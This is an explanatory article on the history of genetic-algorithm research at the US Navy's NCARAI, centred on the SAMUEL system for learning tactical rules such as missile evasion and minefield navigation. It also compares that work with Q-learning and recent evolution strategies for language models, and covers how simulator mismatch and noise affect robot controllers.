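# Evolutionary computation and machine learning at the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence

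## The Navy centre, its researchers and the problem they set out to solve

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that imitate natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones and varies the copies. In the 1980s and 1990s a small group at the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI), a branch of the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, used one such method, the genetic algorithm, to learn decision rules for simulated aircraft, underwater vehicles and real robots. John Grefenstette built the group's best-known program, SAMUEL, with Connie Ramsey and Alan Schultz. William Spears and Kenneth De Jong analysed the genetic operators mathematically, and Diana Gordon studied how to keep an agent within safety constraints while it keeps adapting.

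### From expert systems to learning

The Naval Research Laboratory founded NCARAI in 1981. A steering group from the US intelligence agencies visited three years later, and the Intelligence Research & Development Council's *Artificial Intelligence Steering Group Meeting Minutes* (1984) describe the centre's purpose at the time as bringing fifteen years of Navy-sponsored AI research to fruition and moving it from universities into military use. Jude Franklin, the director, and his staff presented expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), language processing and the fusion of sensor data. Learning was a small part of the presentations. It appeared on a slide of critical technologies and as a feature the staff had yet to add to a program for troubleshooting electronics.

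In *A Timeline of NRL's Autonomous Systems Research* (2011), the Naval Research Laboratory attributed the centre's founding to the importance of AI for autonomous and human-centred systems. That probably reads a later interest back into 1981. Schultz, who became the centre's director, dated its push for autonomous systems to the late 1980s and early 1990s in an interview for AFCEA's *Navy Artificial Intelligence Aids Actionable Intelligence*, and said the rest of the Defense Department took a while to recognise its value. The centre still exists, and the Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI)* page lists its main efforts as intelligent agents, human-machine teaming, machine learning and autonomous systems. Its sections for adaptive, intelligent, interactive and perceptual systems share much of the work.

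Trouble with expert systems pushed the centre towards learning. The rules for these systems had to be obtained from human experts, a difficulty that AI researchers of the time called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Three of the laboratory's managers, Davis, Meyrowitz and Shumaker, described the Navy's experience of it in *Transitioning Expert System Technology*. The Navy ran several hundred different electronic systems, too many for a separate expert system each. Some had no human expert, and even a good expert could not list every route from symptom to cause. The centre's answer for electronics was a reusable tool, the Fault Isolation Shell, which took about three years to build and another year and a half to test, refine and document. Davis and colleagues presented SAMUEL as a newer approach to the same bottleneck, in which the program finds the rules itself.

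Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, took on the harder problem of learning tactics for what they called sequential decision tasks. In such a task, an agent reads its sensors, picks an action, finds itself in a new situation and picks again, and it may find out only at the end how well it did. Of the standard learning methods of the day, inductive learning needed a large stock of examples with the right answers attached, and explanation-based learning needed a thorough theory of the domain plus some expert behaviour to explain. The group had neither for a pilot dodging a missile. Experts could have written a critic to grade every move, but the group reckoned that this would take about as much effort as writing the rules by hand.

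Grefenstette and colleagues could use a simulator, but they distinguished it from the theory they lacked. A program that shows what the missile does after a left turn gives no practical procedure for working out the best turn. People already wrote tactical rules by trying a set in a simulator, watching it fail and amending it, and the group wanted to automate that process. Keeping the trials in simulation also kept bad rules away from real equipment, where a mistake could be expensive or dangerous.

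The researchers had considered three alternatives to genetic algorithms. Adaptive control theory needs a tractable mathematical model of the system. Dynamic programming, which computes the best action for every state, doesn't need a complete model but works only with a fairly small number of states. The temporal difference method, which Richard Sutton published in 1988, learns from experience by comparing successive predictions. It needs enough memory to store information about individual states, and the agent must be able to identify its current state unambiguously. Based on these requirements, genetic algorithms were the remaining candidate for very large state spaces.

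### The people

Several of the group came to genetic algorithms through John Holland of the University of Michigan, who developed them, or through his student De Jong. De Jong received his doctorate from Michigan in 1975 and joined the faculty of George Mason University in 1984, according to that university. He worked with the Navy centre as a university collaborator and wrote papers with its staff. He supervised Stephen Smith, who received his doctorate from the University of Pittsburgh in 1980, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Kenneth Alan De Jong*. Smith's program LS-1 became the model for SAMUEL.

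De Jong's thesis, *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, introduced a way to measure whether these algorithms work, which the subject had lacked. He assembled a set of test functions, including discontinuous ones and ones with several peaks, and scored each algorithm in two ways. On-line performance counts every trial, which suits a system that must keep working while it adapts. Off-line performance counts only the trials that bring an improvement, which suits a search that can test candidate solutions away from the system it will control. SAMUEL, which learned in a simulator, would belong to the off-line case.

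Even the simplest genetic algorithm beat random search across De Jong's tests, though chance effects easily disrupted it until he adjusted its parameters and modified the basic scheme. Two standard optimisation methods did better than the genetic algorithms on the smooth, bowl-like functions they were designed for, but worse on the discontinuous and many-peaked ones. De Jong concluded that genetic algorithms hold a place between specialised local methods and blind search.

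Grefenstette also took his doctorate at Pittsburgh in 1980, on automaton networks, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *John Joseph Grefenstette* entry, and later supervised students at Vanderbilt University. He edited the proceedings of the first international conference on genetic algorithms, held in Pittsburgh in July 1985 according to dblp's *1st ICGA 1985* page. He was program chair of the second, in July 1987. Its front matter (Grefenstette, 1987) lists eight committee members, two of whom gave NCARAI as their address. They were Grefenstette and Lashon Booker, who worked on simulated organisms that learn. De Jong and Smith were also on the committee, which Holland chaired. According to SIGEVO's *ICGAs* page, the conference was held every two years until it merged into the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference.

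Ramsey and Schultz both gave NCARAI as their address on the 1990 paper. Schultz had taken a master's degree at George Mason in 1988. He later set up the laboratory's robotics facility, and was also running NCARAI by the time of Bowie's *Schultz Named as First Director of Autonomous Systems Research Laboratory* (2010). Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, worked at the laboratory's AI centre from June 1986 to June 2001, according to her curriculum vitae (Spears, 2009), and then moved to the University of Wyoming. William Spears worked at the same centre and moderated an electronic digest for the field from a Navy address. The digest had 2,700 subscribers, according to CCL's *GA Digest* entry.

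### How a genetic algorithm works

In its traditional form a genetic algorithm works on strings of bits. Take strings of six bits, and let the fitness of a string, the score that decides how many offspring it gets, be simply the number of ones in it. The best string is obviously 111111, but the algorithm has no access to that fact. It can only submit strings and receive scores. It starts with a random population, here of four:

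| String | Fitness | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 110110 | 4 | 2 |
| 001001 | 2 | 1 |
| 100000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 000100 | 1 | 0.5 |

Selection comes first. *An Overview of Evolutionary Computation*, by Spears, De Jong and colleagues, describes the traditional scheme, in which a string with twice the average fitness tends to have twice as many children as an average one. The average fitness here is 2, which gives the last column. The draw is random, so suppose it yields two copies of 110110, one of 001001 and one of 100000, and 000100 dies out.

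Crossover then pairs the parents and swaps their tails. Cutting 110110 and 001001 after the fifth bit and exchanging the last bits gives the children 110111 and 001000, with fitness 5 and 1, so one child is better than both parents and the other is worse. Cutting the other pair, 110110 and 100000, after the third bit gives 110000 and 100110, with fitness 2 and 3. The children replace the parents, and the average fitness has risen from 2 to 2.75.

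One of the four strings, 001000, is now well below average and will quite likely leave no offspring. It is also the only string with a one in the third place. If it disappears, every remaining string will have a zero there, and crossover cannot bring the one back. Mutation can, because it flips any bit with a small probability. Spears and colleagues give one bit in a thousand as typical. At that rate, a population of four would have about one flip every forty generations, so a population this small is useful only for illustration. The cycle of scoring, selection, crossover and mutation repeats until a stopping condition is met.

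The procedure does not depend on where the score comes from. Spears and colleagues note that it may be a simple formula or the result of an elaborate simulation. This flexibility made the method attractive to people who had a simulator and little else.

### Single rules or whole plans

A controller for an aircraft is a set of rules, each pairing a condition with an action, such as "if the missile is close and behind, turn hard left." Genetic algorithms that evolve such rules differ in what one member of the population represents. In Holland's classifier system, each member is a single rule. The whole population controls the agent, and the genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the more useful old ones. In Smith's LS-1, each member is a complete rule set, so a population of a hundred holds a hundred competing controllers. Researchers came to call these the Michigan and Pittsburgh approaches,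 after the universities where they began.

Grefenstette and colleagues followed Smith. In SAMUEL each candidate is a whole plan, which controls the agent through a number of simulated episodes and earns a fitness from the results, and crossover exchanges rules between plans. The choice fits tasks where the score arrives late. A payoff at the end of an episode is a natural verdict on the plan that ran it, whereas a classifier system must first work out which of the many rules that fired deserve the credit. (SAMUEL does keep a score for each rule too, for other purposes.)

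The 1990 paper acknowledges that this choice limits the system. Crossover in SAMUEL does not change the inside of a rule, so the system does not attempt to build new high-level concepts from raw sensor messages, as classifier systems do. In return, its rules could use readable conditions on named sensors instead of strings of bits. This made it easier to put in an expert's existing rules and to explain to an operator what the system had learned. Both advantages mattered to a laboratory trying to get software out to the fleet.

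The group also applied the genetic algorithm to ordinary classification. De Jong and William Spears built GABIL, which evolves sets of rules from labelled examples to distinguish members of a category from non-members. Their 1993 paper with Gordon, *Using Genetic Algorithms for Concept Learning*, won one of the laboratory's publication awards the following year.

### The Evasive Maneuvers task

The group's recurring test case for SAMUEL was a small simulation, partly inspired by earlier work of Erickson and Zytkow, in which a plane has to avoid an approaching missile. The missile starts out faster and steers towards the plane's predicted position, but the plane can turn more tightly. The missile loses speed with each manoeuvre, and below a certain threshold it can no longer steer and falls, so the plane survives by making it turn repeatedly.

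The plan knows the situation only through six sensors:

| Sensor | What it measures | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| last-turn | the plane's current turning rate, from -180 to 180 degrees in steps of 45 | 9 |
| time | time since the plane detected the missile, from 0 to 19 | 20 |
| range | distance to the missile, from 0 to 1500 in steps of 100 | 16 |
| bearing | direction from the plane to the missile, as hours on a clock face | 12 |
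| heading | the missile's direction relative to the plane, in steps of 10 degrees | 36 |
| speed | the missile's speed over the ground, from 0 to 1000 in steps of 50 | 21 |

The only control is the turning rate, which has the same nine settings as the first sensor. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 26 million combinations (Grefenstette and colleagues write "over 25 million"). With nine possible turns for each combination, a plan might contain any of more than 225 million fully specific rules. An episode lasts at most twenty seconds, with one reading a second, so a learner would need some 1.3 million full-length episodes to meet every combination even once. Each useful rule therefore has to cover many situations.

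The sensors are also coarse. The plane and missile move through continuous two-dimensional space, and many different positions produce identical readings, even though some of those positions may call for different turns. This was the group's main reason for not using dynamic programming and temporal difference methods. Realistic sensors would also add noise. The learner starts with no model of the missile because the group wanted tactics for opponents too complicated to predict.

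Feedback consists of one number at the end of the episode. If the plane escapes, the payoff is 1000. If the missile hits it *t* seconds after detection, the payoff is 10*t*, which ranges from 10 to 200. Rewarding delay matters early on, when hardly any plan escapes, because selection can still favour plans that delay the hit over those that fly straight into the missile. However, the average payoff then mixes two kinds of success. A plan that always delays the hit until eleven seconds after detection averages 110 per episode, while one that escapes one time in ten and is otherwise hit after one second averages 109.

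## How SAMUEL learned tactical rules

SAMUEL used the single payoff at the end of an episode to adjust the score of every rule that had taken part and to determine how many offspring the whole plan would have. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, had already combined the rule and plan levels in a program called RUDI, and his results supported the idea that a learner does better with both.

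SAMUEL stands for Strategy Acquisition Method Using Empirical Learning and also honours Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning. *Incremental Learning of Control Strategies with Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1989) describes the system's three modules: the simulator and its interfaces, a rule interpreter that controls the plane, and a genetic algorithm that revises the plans.

### From sensor readings to a turn

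A rule in SAMUEL pairs ranges of sensor readings with an action. In one example from Grefenstette and colleagues, the plane turns by 90 degrees if its last turn was between 0 and 45 degrees, the time is between 4 and 14, the range is between 500 and 1400, the missile's heading is between 330 and 90, and the missile's speed is between 50 and 850. Headings are circular, so 330 to 90 passes through zero. The rule has no condition on bearing. Its strength, the estimated payoff when it fires, is 750.

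People can read such a rule, but it is harder to see why it works. The group paraphrased one learned rule roughly as telling the plane to turn gently towards the missile if the plane has not just turned and a missile of medium speed is behind it. Explaining why that helps would require a theory of the domain, which the group was still planning to build.

In the 1990 experiments a plan could hold at most 32 rules, for some 26 million combinations of readings. Some situations will fit no rule exactly, so SAMUEL accepts partial matches. It counts how many of each rule's conditions the current readings satisfy and keeps the rules with the highest count. Suppose a plan contains four rules, each with conditions on all six sensors:

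| Rule | Conditions satisfied | Turn | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90 | 600 |
| B | 5 | 90 | 300 |
| C | 5 | -45 | 200 |
| D | 4 | 180 | 900 |

Rule D drops out despite its strength. Each remaining turn receives one bid, equal to the strength of its strongest rule, so the turn of 90 degrees gets 600 and the turn of -45 gets 200. Rule B adds nothing to either bid. SAMUEL then chooses a turn at random in proportion to the bids, so the plane turns by 90 degrees three times out of four. In classifier systems where all the matching rules vote, many weak rules can together select an action that usually ends badly, and the single bid prevents this. Because the choice is random, SAMUEL also sometimes tries the turn with the lower bid and keeps collecting evidence about it.

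### Sharing out the payoff

If the draw picks the turn of 90 degrees, both A and B count as active. When the episode ends, SAMUEL updates every rule that was active during it, a method the group called the Profit Sharing Plan. A rule that set up the escape early gets the same payoff as the last one to fire. A useless rule that happens to fire during an escape also gains, until further episodes correct the estimate.

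For each rule SAMUEL keeps a running mean and variance of the payoff, and after an episode it moves both by a small fraction *c*:

mean ← (1 − *c*) × mean + *c* × payoff

variance ← (1 − *c*) × variance + *c* × (mean − payoff)²

strength = mean − standard deviation

The 1990 experiments set *c* to 0.01. A rule with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 200 has a strength of 400. If the plane escapes, the payoff is 1000 and the new mean is 0.99 × 600 + 0.01 × 1000 = 604. The variance goes from 40,000 to 0.99 × 40,000 + 0.01 × (604 − 1000)², or about 41,170. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises to 203, and the strength to 401. If the missile hits after ten seconds instead, the payoff is 100. The mean falls to 595, the standard deviation rises to 205 and the strength drops to 390. The strength rises by only about one point after the escape but falls by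 ten after the hit, because both payoffs are far from the mean and so increase the standard deviation.

The group subtracted the standard deviation from the mean so that SAMUEL would favour actions with reliable payoffs. This has a large effect when payoffs lie near two extremes. Suppose a failure has a payoff of 100. A rule that leads to escape half the time settles at a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 450, so its strength is only 100. A rule that leads to escape nine times out of ten has a mean of 910, a standard deviation of 270 and a strength of 640. If the two rules recommend different turns, SAMUEL is more than six times as likely to choose the better rule's turn, whereas it would be less than twice as likely if strength were based on the mean alone.

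### From one generation to the next

Most genetic algorithms start from random candidates, but SAMUEL started from identical plans. Each had the same nine rules, one for each turning rate, with no conditions. The rules had equal strengths, so the plane wandered at random. The plans still earned different scores because each was tested on its own random set of starting positions.

The SPECIALIZE operator creates specific rules from general ones that fired before the plane escaped. Suppose the unconditional rule for a 90-degree turn fired at time 4, with the missile at range 500 and bearing 6, and the plane escaped. If the plan has room for another rule, SPECIALIZE adds one that makes the same turn only in similar circumstances. For each sensor, the new condition extends halfway from the reading to either end of the scale. Time 4 becomes 2 to 11, range 500 becomes 300 to 1000 (250 is not a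 legal reading), and bearing 6 becomes 3 to 9 on the clock face. The new rule starts with a high strength, so SAMUEL is likely to try it soon.

SAMUEL calculates a plan's fitness by averaging its payoff over a fixed number of episodes, usually 20, and subtracting a baseline. The baseline slowly follows the population's mean payoff minus one standard deviation, and plans below it have no offspring. If the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is 100, the baseline is 300, and a plan that averages 500 has a fitness of 200, twice that of an average plan. If the mean later rises to 850 and the standard deviation falls to 50, a plan that averages 900 also has twice the fitness of an average plan, although its payoff is only 6% higher. Without the baseline, selection would grow weaker as the plans improved.

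Crossover uses the record of recent episodes to divide the rules of two parent plans between two offspring. If four rules fired in sequence during a successful evasion, crossover assigns all four to the same offspring where possible. The sequence may still work differently because the offspring's other rules also bid. Mutation makes random changes within rules, for example widening a range condition from 500–1000 to 200–1000.

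Schultz and Grefenstette, in *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (1992), added four operators:

| Operator | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CREEP | at random | changes a value by the smallest possible step, such as 150–200 to 140–200 |
| GENERALIZE | a rule fired on a partial match in a successful episode | adds a version whose conditions include the readings at that moment |
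| MERGE | two strong rules recommend the same action | adds a rule that covers every situation either of them covers |
| DELETE | a rule is weak, has not fired recently, or has a stronger rule that covers all its cases | removes the rule |

By then, every operator except DELETE worked on a copy of a rule and left the original in the plan. The altered rule had to compete with the original, so a harmful change did little damage and the researchers could apply the operators much more aggressively.

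The group called the operators that draw on an agent's experience Lamarckian. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life, whereas in Darwin's account variation is undirected and selection preserves the useful variations. Biologists have generally found no Lamarckian mechanism in nature, but a programmer can write one. SPECIALIZE and GENERALIZE edit a plan according to what happened in flight, and the plan's offspring inherit the edits. Crossover is also Lamarckian when it keeps successful sequences together. CREEP is ordinary mutation because it makes changes without using the agent's experience.

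### What the experiments found

On the missile task, a plane flying at random escaped the missile about 31% of the time. Schultz and Grefenstette reported that after 50 generations, a plane using the learned plans escaped about 82% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. In these runs, the missile always started at the same distance and speed, and only its direction varied. With the 1990 settings of 100 plans and 20 episodes per plan, 50 generations amount to 100,000 simulated episodes. Neither the 1990 nor the 1992 paper includes a comparison with another learning method or an expert's rules on the task, so the 82% is evidence that SAMUEL learned, but not that it did better than the alternatives would have.

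In the 1990 experiments, Grefenstette and colleagues tested parts of the system, also with 20 runs for each version. Every ten generations, they retested the top fifth of the population on 100 episodes, chose the best plan and measured its success on 100 more. In one comparison, they switched crossover off. The remaining search was still capable, and they likened it to simulated annealing, a standard method that accepts harmful random changes readily at first and rarely later. The full system performed significantly better throughout the run.

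That result supports crossover as SAMUEL used it, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from mixing rules or from grouping successful sequences. Grefenstette's earlier experiments had found that the grouping speeds up learning. Both versions also used a mutation rate of 0.01, and a search that depends on mutation alone might have done better with a higher rate.

The other comparison concerned how to divide a fixed total of 2,000 episodes per generation among candidates. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette had argued in 1988 that a genetic algorithm should test many candidates briefly instead of a few thoroughly. Each candidate's score is then unreliable, but good components occur in many candidates, so the population as a whole still gives a fair estimate of their worth. They had confirmed this on an image-alignment problem.

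Results with SAMUEL only partly matched their finding. A population of 20 plans with 100 episodes each improved quickly and then levelled off as the plans became alike, as the theory would suggest. But 500 plans with 4 episodes each improved more slowly at first than 100 plans with 20 episodes each, and caught up later. The group thought this was because crossover needs successful episodes to find sequences worth keeping together. At the 31% success rate of random flying, nearly a quarter of the plans would have no successes in four episodes, while a plan would average about six successes in 20. The group settled on 100 plans and 20 episodes. It was also moving SAMUEL to a 128-processor computer, which could test the whole population in the time one plan takes to run 20 episodes.

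### Scoring whole plans or valuing states

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. A 1996 survey of the field covered only methods that learn the value of states. In *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (1999), Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette argued for searching over whole plans and compared evolution with Q-learning, the best-known temporal difference method. For every pair of state and action, Q-learning stores an estimate of the total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate available in the next state.

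The main example concerns an agent whose sensors cannot tell two states apart. The agent starts in a red or a green state with equal probability and moves left or right. Going right from red leads to a blue state, and going left from green leads to another that looks the same. The averages in the paper imply that going left gives a reward of 3 in the blue state reached from red and −4 in the one reached from green, while going right gives 1 in both. Going right from green gives an immediate reward of 0.75.

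Q-learning has one entry for "blue" and averages the two states. Left gets (3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5 and right gets 1, so the agent always goes right in blue. Blue now appears to be worth 1, which is more than 0.75, so the agent heads there from green as well. A better plan avoids blue when it starts from green, and can then safely go left in blue:

| Start | Q-learning's plan | Best plan for these sensors |
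|---|---|---|
| Red | right to blue, then right: 1 | right to blue, then left: 3 |
| Green | left to blue, then right: 1 | right: 0.75 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.875 |

Evolution can find the better plan because it scores the two choices together. In tests by Moriarty and colleagues, Q-learning settled on the inferior plan in every run, while a simple evolutionary algorithm consistently brought 80% of its population to the better one. Sensors that could separate the blue states would allow an average of 2, so evolution made up most of the loss caused by the poor sensors. The researchers built the example to show this, and they acknowledged that a value-learning agent can often resolve such ambiguities if it also remembers earlier observations. Still, the missile task's coarse sensors posed the same difficulty.

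The review also cites a 1993 study in which Whitley and colleagues compared their evolutionary system, GENITOR, with a temporal difference method on a standard control problem, balancing a pole. GENITOR learned about as fast and generalised about as well. When they made the problem much harder, GENITOR was more consistent. The frequent failures seemed to make the temporal difference method predict failure everywhere, while GENITOR discarded the plans that failed.

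In their review, Moriarty and colleagues conceded that evolution is hard to use on real equipment because it needs a great many trials, some of them with very bad plans. Temporal difference methods have a similar problem, and the review recommended simulation for both.

Evolution can also lose good rules for rare situations. If a situation hardly ever comes up, a harmful mutation in the rule for it does not lower the plan's fitness, so such mutations accumulate. A table of state values keeps the old information, though a neural network trained on state values can lose it too. In SAMUEL, DELETE could also remove a rule merely because it had not fired recently.

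The last weakness was that evolutionary algorithms had proofs of convergence to the best plan only for restricted classes of problems. Q-learning has a more general proof, but it assumes that the agent can identify every state and visits each one infinitely often. Neither body of theory could predict how much experience a realistic task would take. The review recommended combining the approaches, and counted SAMUEL's rule strengths as borrowed from temporal difference learning. The resemblance is loose, because the Profit Sharing Plan uses the final payoff and does not compare successive predictions.

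### Evolutionary search today

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* that policy-gradient methods now produce the strongest results in areas from robot locomotion to the training of language models. These methods adjust the weights of a neural network in small steps that make well-rewarded actions more likely. Like SAMUEL, they improve the plan directly, but they calculate the direction of improvement, whereas SAMUEL varied its plans and selected among them. Policy-gradient methods have therefore replaced methods based on tables of state values as the most important competitor to evolution.

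Evolution compares best with gradient methods when the task keeps changing, a strength that Moriarty and colleagues had already listed. Nisioti and colleagues compared gradient methods with two evolutionary methods on tasks that changed repeatedly without warning. One was a genetic algorithm that mutates network weights. The other was evolution strategies, which keep one network, test many randomly perturbed copies and move the network towards the copies that score well. In 8 of 18 settings, evolution strategies combined learning new tasks and remembering old ones significantly better than every gradient method, and no gradient method did significantly better than evolution strategies in any setting. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in 10 settings but always forgot more than evolution strategies did. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the gradient methods earned higher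 rewards even when the task stayed the same. Nisioti and colleagues also accept that evolution usually needs more trials.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, also applied evolution strategies to language models. They trained all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies at a time. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. One model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 37.3% with evolution strategies and at best 14.8% with GRPO, a gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO became a standard choice after its use in DeepSeek-R1, according to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026).

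Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same model and puzzle and got 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. GRPO's score on this model nearly quadrupled between the two papers, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the advantage evolution strategies had in 2025.

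Abdi and colleagues also found that their evolved model gradually lost earlier abilities, and its score on a common-sense test fell by about 10%, while the GRPO model held steady. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attributed such losses to overfitting on small training sets and found that earlier abilities largely survived under suitable settings. In their comparison, GRPO improved single answers more, but evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts at each problem, apparently because GRPO narrows the range of answers a model produces.

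Perturbing billions of weights is also taking fewer computing resources. The EGGROLL method, from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), builds each perturbation from much smaller matrices. Kaya and Hashemi calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that, under a simplified model, using these matrices adds less than 0.1% to the sampling noise in a layer 4,096 units wide. They also improved the method in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

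Hybrids of the kind Moriarty and colleagues recommended have become a field of their own. *EvoRL* (2025) describes systems in which a gradient learner and an evolving population train side by side and share their experience. The programs most like SAMUEL, though, evolve policies people can read. *BASIL* (2025) evolves compact sets of symbolic rules. Genetti and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, evolve decision trees and use Q-learning to choose the action at each leaf, so their method, like SAMUEL, assigns credit at two levels. Readable policies can still perform worse, and they cite earlier work that found an interpretable model's weaker results might be unacceptable where late deliveries are expensive.

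## From simulation to robots, and the search for a controller's failures

SAMUEL needed about 100,000 episodes to learn to evade the missile. An episode can last twenty seconds, so a real plane might have to fly for 23 days without a break, and the missile would hit it in most of the early encounters. A simulator avoids these losses and, as Schultz and Grefenstette pointed out, can often run faster than real time. Later researchers found that evolving controllers directly on robots was slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, needed only 100 generations to evolve the ability to move around without collisions, but these took 65 hours. Batteries also run down, and robots break under constant random battering.

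Rules learned in simulation may come to depend on some feature of the simulator that the real world lacks. Researchers working on classifier systems usually ignored this problem, because they tested each system in the same simulated world where it had learned. Grefenstette and colleagues separated the training model, in which SAMUEL learns, from the target environment, in which its plans have to work, and measured the effect of differences between the two.

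### When training and target differ

For both roles they used versions of the missile simulator, so they knew exactly what the differences were. The first experiment varied the conditions at the start of an episode:

| | Fixed conditions | Variable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the missile | 1000 | 800 to 1200 |
| Missile's heading | straight at the plane | up to 72 degrees to either side |
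| Missile's speed | 700 | 560 to 840 |
| Direction of approach | random | random |

SAMUEL learned for 200 generations under each set of conditions, and the group tested the resulting plans under both. Plans learned under fixed starting conditions did well under those conditions and much worse under variable ones. Grefenstette and colleagues gave an example of how this could happen. If the missile always starts at the same speed, a plan can succeed by waiting three steps and then turning hard right, without ever reacting to the missile. The same timing would fail against a faster or slower missile.

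Plans from variable training did well under both conditions, though they improved more slowly on the fixed starts, probably because their training rarely included similar ones. The group also tested the best plan from each run in 21 environments that shifted gradually from fixed to variable conditions. Plans from fixed training performed steadily worse as the starts became more varied, while those from variable training remained effective throughout and were only slightly less effective than the others when every start was fixed.

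SAMUEL's 82% escape rate came from tests in which missiles started at a fixed distance and speed. The same plans would probably have had a lower escape rate against missiles that started at other distances and speeds.

The second experiment compared clean sensors with noisy ones. The group added random errors to the readings of the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the sensor's range. If the missile's true heading was 66 degrees, for example, the error might be 22, and the sensor would round the result of 88 to 90. The standard deviation for heading was 36 degrees, and about a third of the errors would be larger than that, so the plane's readings of the missile's heading were often inaccurate.

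Plans that SAMUEL learned with clean sensors did badly with noisy ones, but plans that it learned with noisy sensors did not do significantly worse when the noise disappeared. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded from both experiments that the training model should ideally match the target, but that if a perfect match is impossible, too little regularity is safer than regularities that the target lacks. They also recognised that this puts a burden on whoever builds the simulator, who has to avoid unintended regularities.

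The experiments tested only errors in the simulator's sensors, though the group also identified errors in carrying out an action (the plane turns at a different rate from the one commanded) and errors in the payoff. A real robot also differs from its simulator in ways its builders have not thought of, and a comparison between two versions of one simulator can't include those differences.

### How much noise to add

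In experiments published in 1995, Jakobi and his colleagues found that a simulator can have too much noise, although the 1990 result might suggest that a cautious designer should add plenty. When they gave the simulator more noise than the real robot had, some controllers evolved to use the extra noise. These controllers scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the robot. The noise was present in every trial, so controllers could come to rely on it, as they could on the missile's fixed speed.

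Jakobi addressed this by varying the simulator, including its level of noise, between trials. He listed the interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour needed and modelled them with small random variations, so that a successful controller had to tolerate inaccuracy. He varied everything else in the simulator so much that no controller could succeed by relying on it.

In one test, a Khepera had to drive up a corridor, pass a light on one side and turn to that side at a T-junction. Jakobi's simulator treated the walls as an endless corridor, for which the sensor readings were easy to calculate. Instead of modelling the junction accurately, it varied the readings there at random from trial to trial. The whole program took about 300 lines of code, and the controllers that did reliably well in it also worked robustly on the real robot. With too much variation, however, no reliable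 controller evolves.

During a sabbatical at NCARAI, Meeden studied the kind of noise as well as the amount (*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, 1998). Simulators usually gave each sensor an independent error, as the missile simulator had, but when she recorded two real light sensors an inch apart in a dim room, their readings had a correlation of 98%. She therefore split the simulated noise into a part shared by neighbouring sensors and a part unique to each.

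Meeden then evolved neural networks to keep a Khepera facing a light, first in simulation and then on the robot. Performance fell sharply when the controllers first moved to the robot, whichever kind of noise they had trained with. After further evolution on the robot, with total noise at 5%, the controllers trained with shared noise scored an average of 0.795 out of 1, against 0.763 for the others. With 10% noise, both groups did about equally well, and neither reached 0.795. The differences are small and come from ten runs of each version, but they fit the first half of the 1990 lesson, that a closer match is better, and don't support adding noise for its own sake.

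Randomly varying the simulator from trial to trial is now a common technique in robot learning, called domain randomisation. The 1990 experiments with variable starting conditions were an early, simple case of it.

### The minefield

By 1992 the group had applied SAMUEL to a simulated underwater vehicle, which had to cross a minefield and reach a meeting point before its fuel ran out. The vehicle had 13 sensors, seven of them sonar cells that together covered 70 degrees ahead, and its rules set its speed and turning rate. Because of what the mismatch experiments had shown, Schultz and Grefenstette made the sensors noisy, so the sonar sometimes missed a mine or reported one that wasn't there. Each episode also had a new random arrangement of mines, so a memorised route would not work.

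On the missile task, SAMUEL had started from random flying, which sometimes escaped the missile. Random steering never got the vehicle across the minefield, so there were no successful episodes to learn from. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for getting close. A vehicle that was lost 450 units from the goal received 0.1, compared with 1 for arriving. They also wrote a few starting rules by hand. Under these rules, the vehicle went straight if the goal was roughly ahead and the way was clear, turned hard if something was in front of it, and otherwise turned towards the goal. Its speed was chosen at random.

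With these rules alone, the vehicle got through a field of 25 mines 8% of the time. After learning, it got through 96% of the time, averaged over ten runs. The text of the paper gives this as the result after 100 generations, while its summary table puts it under generation 50, so it is unclear how quickly SAMUEL learned. The researchers then took the best plan and tested it, without further learning, in fields it had not trained for:

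| Minefield | Hand-written rules | Learned plan |
|---|---|---|
| 25 fixed mines | 8% | 96% |
| 25 drifting mines | 1% | 91% |
| 50 fixed mines | 1% | 46% |
| 50 drifting mines | 0% | 41% |

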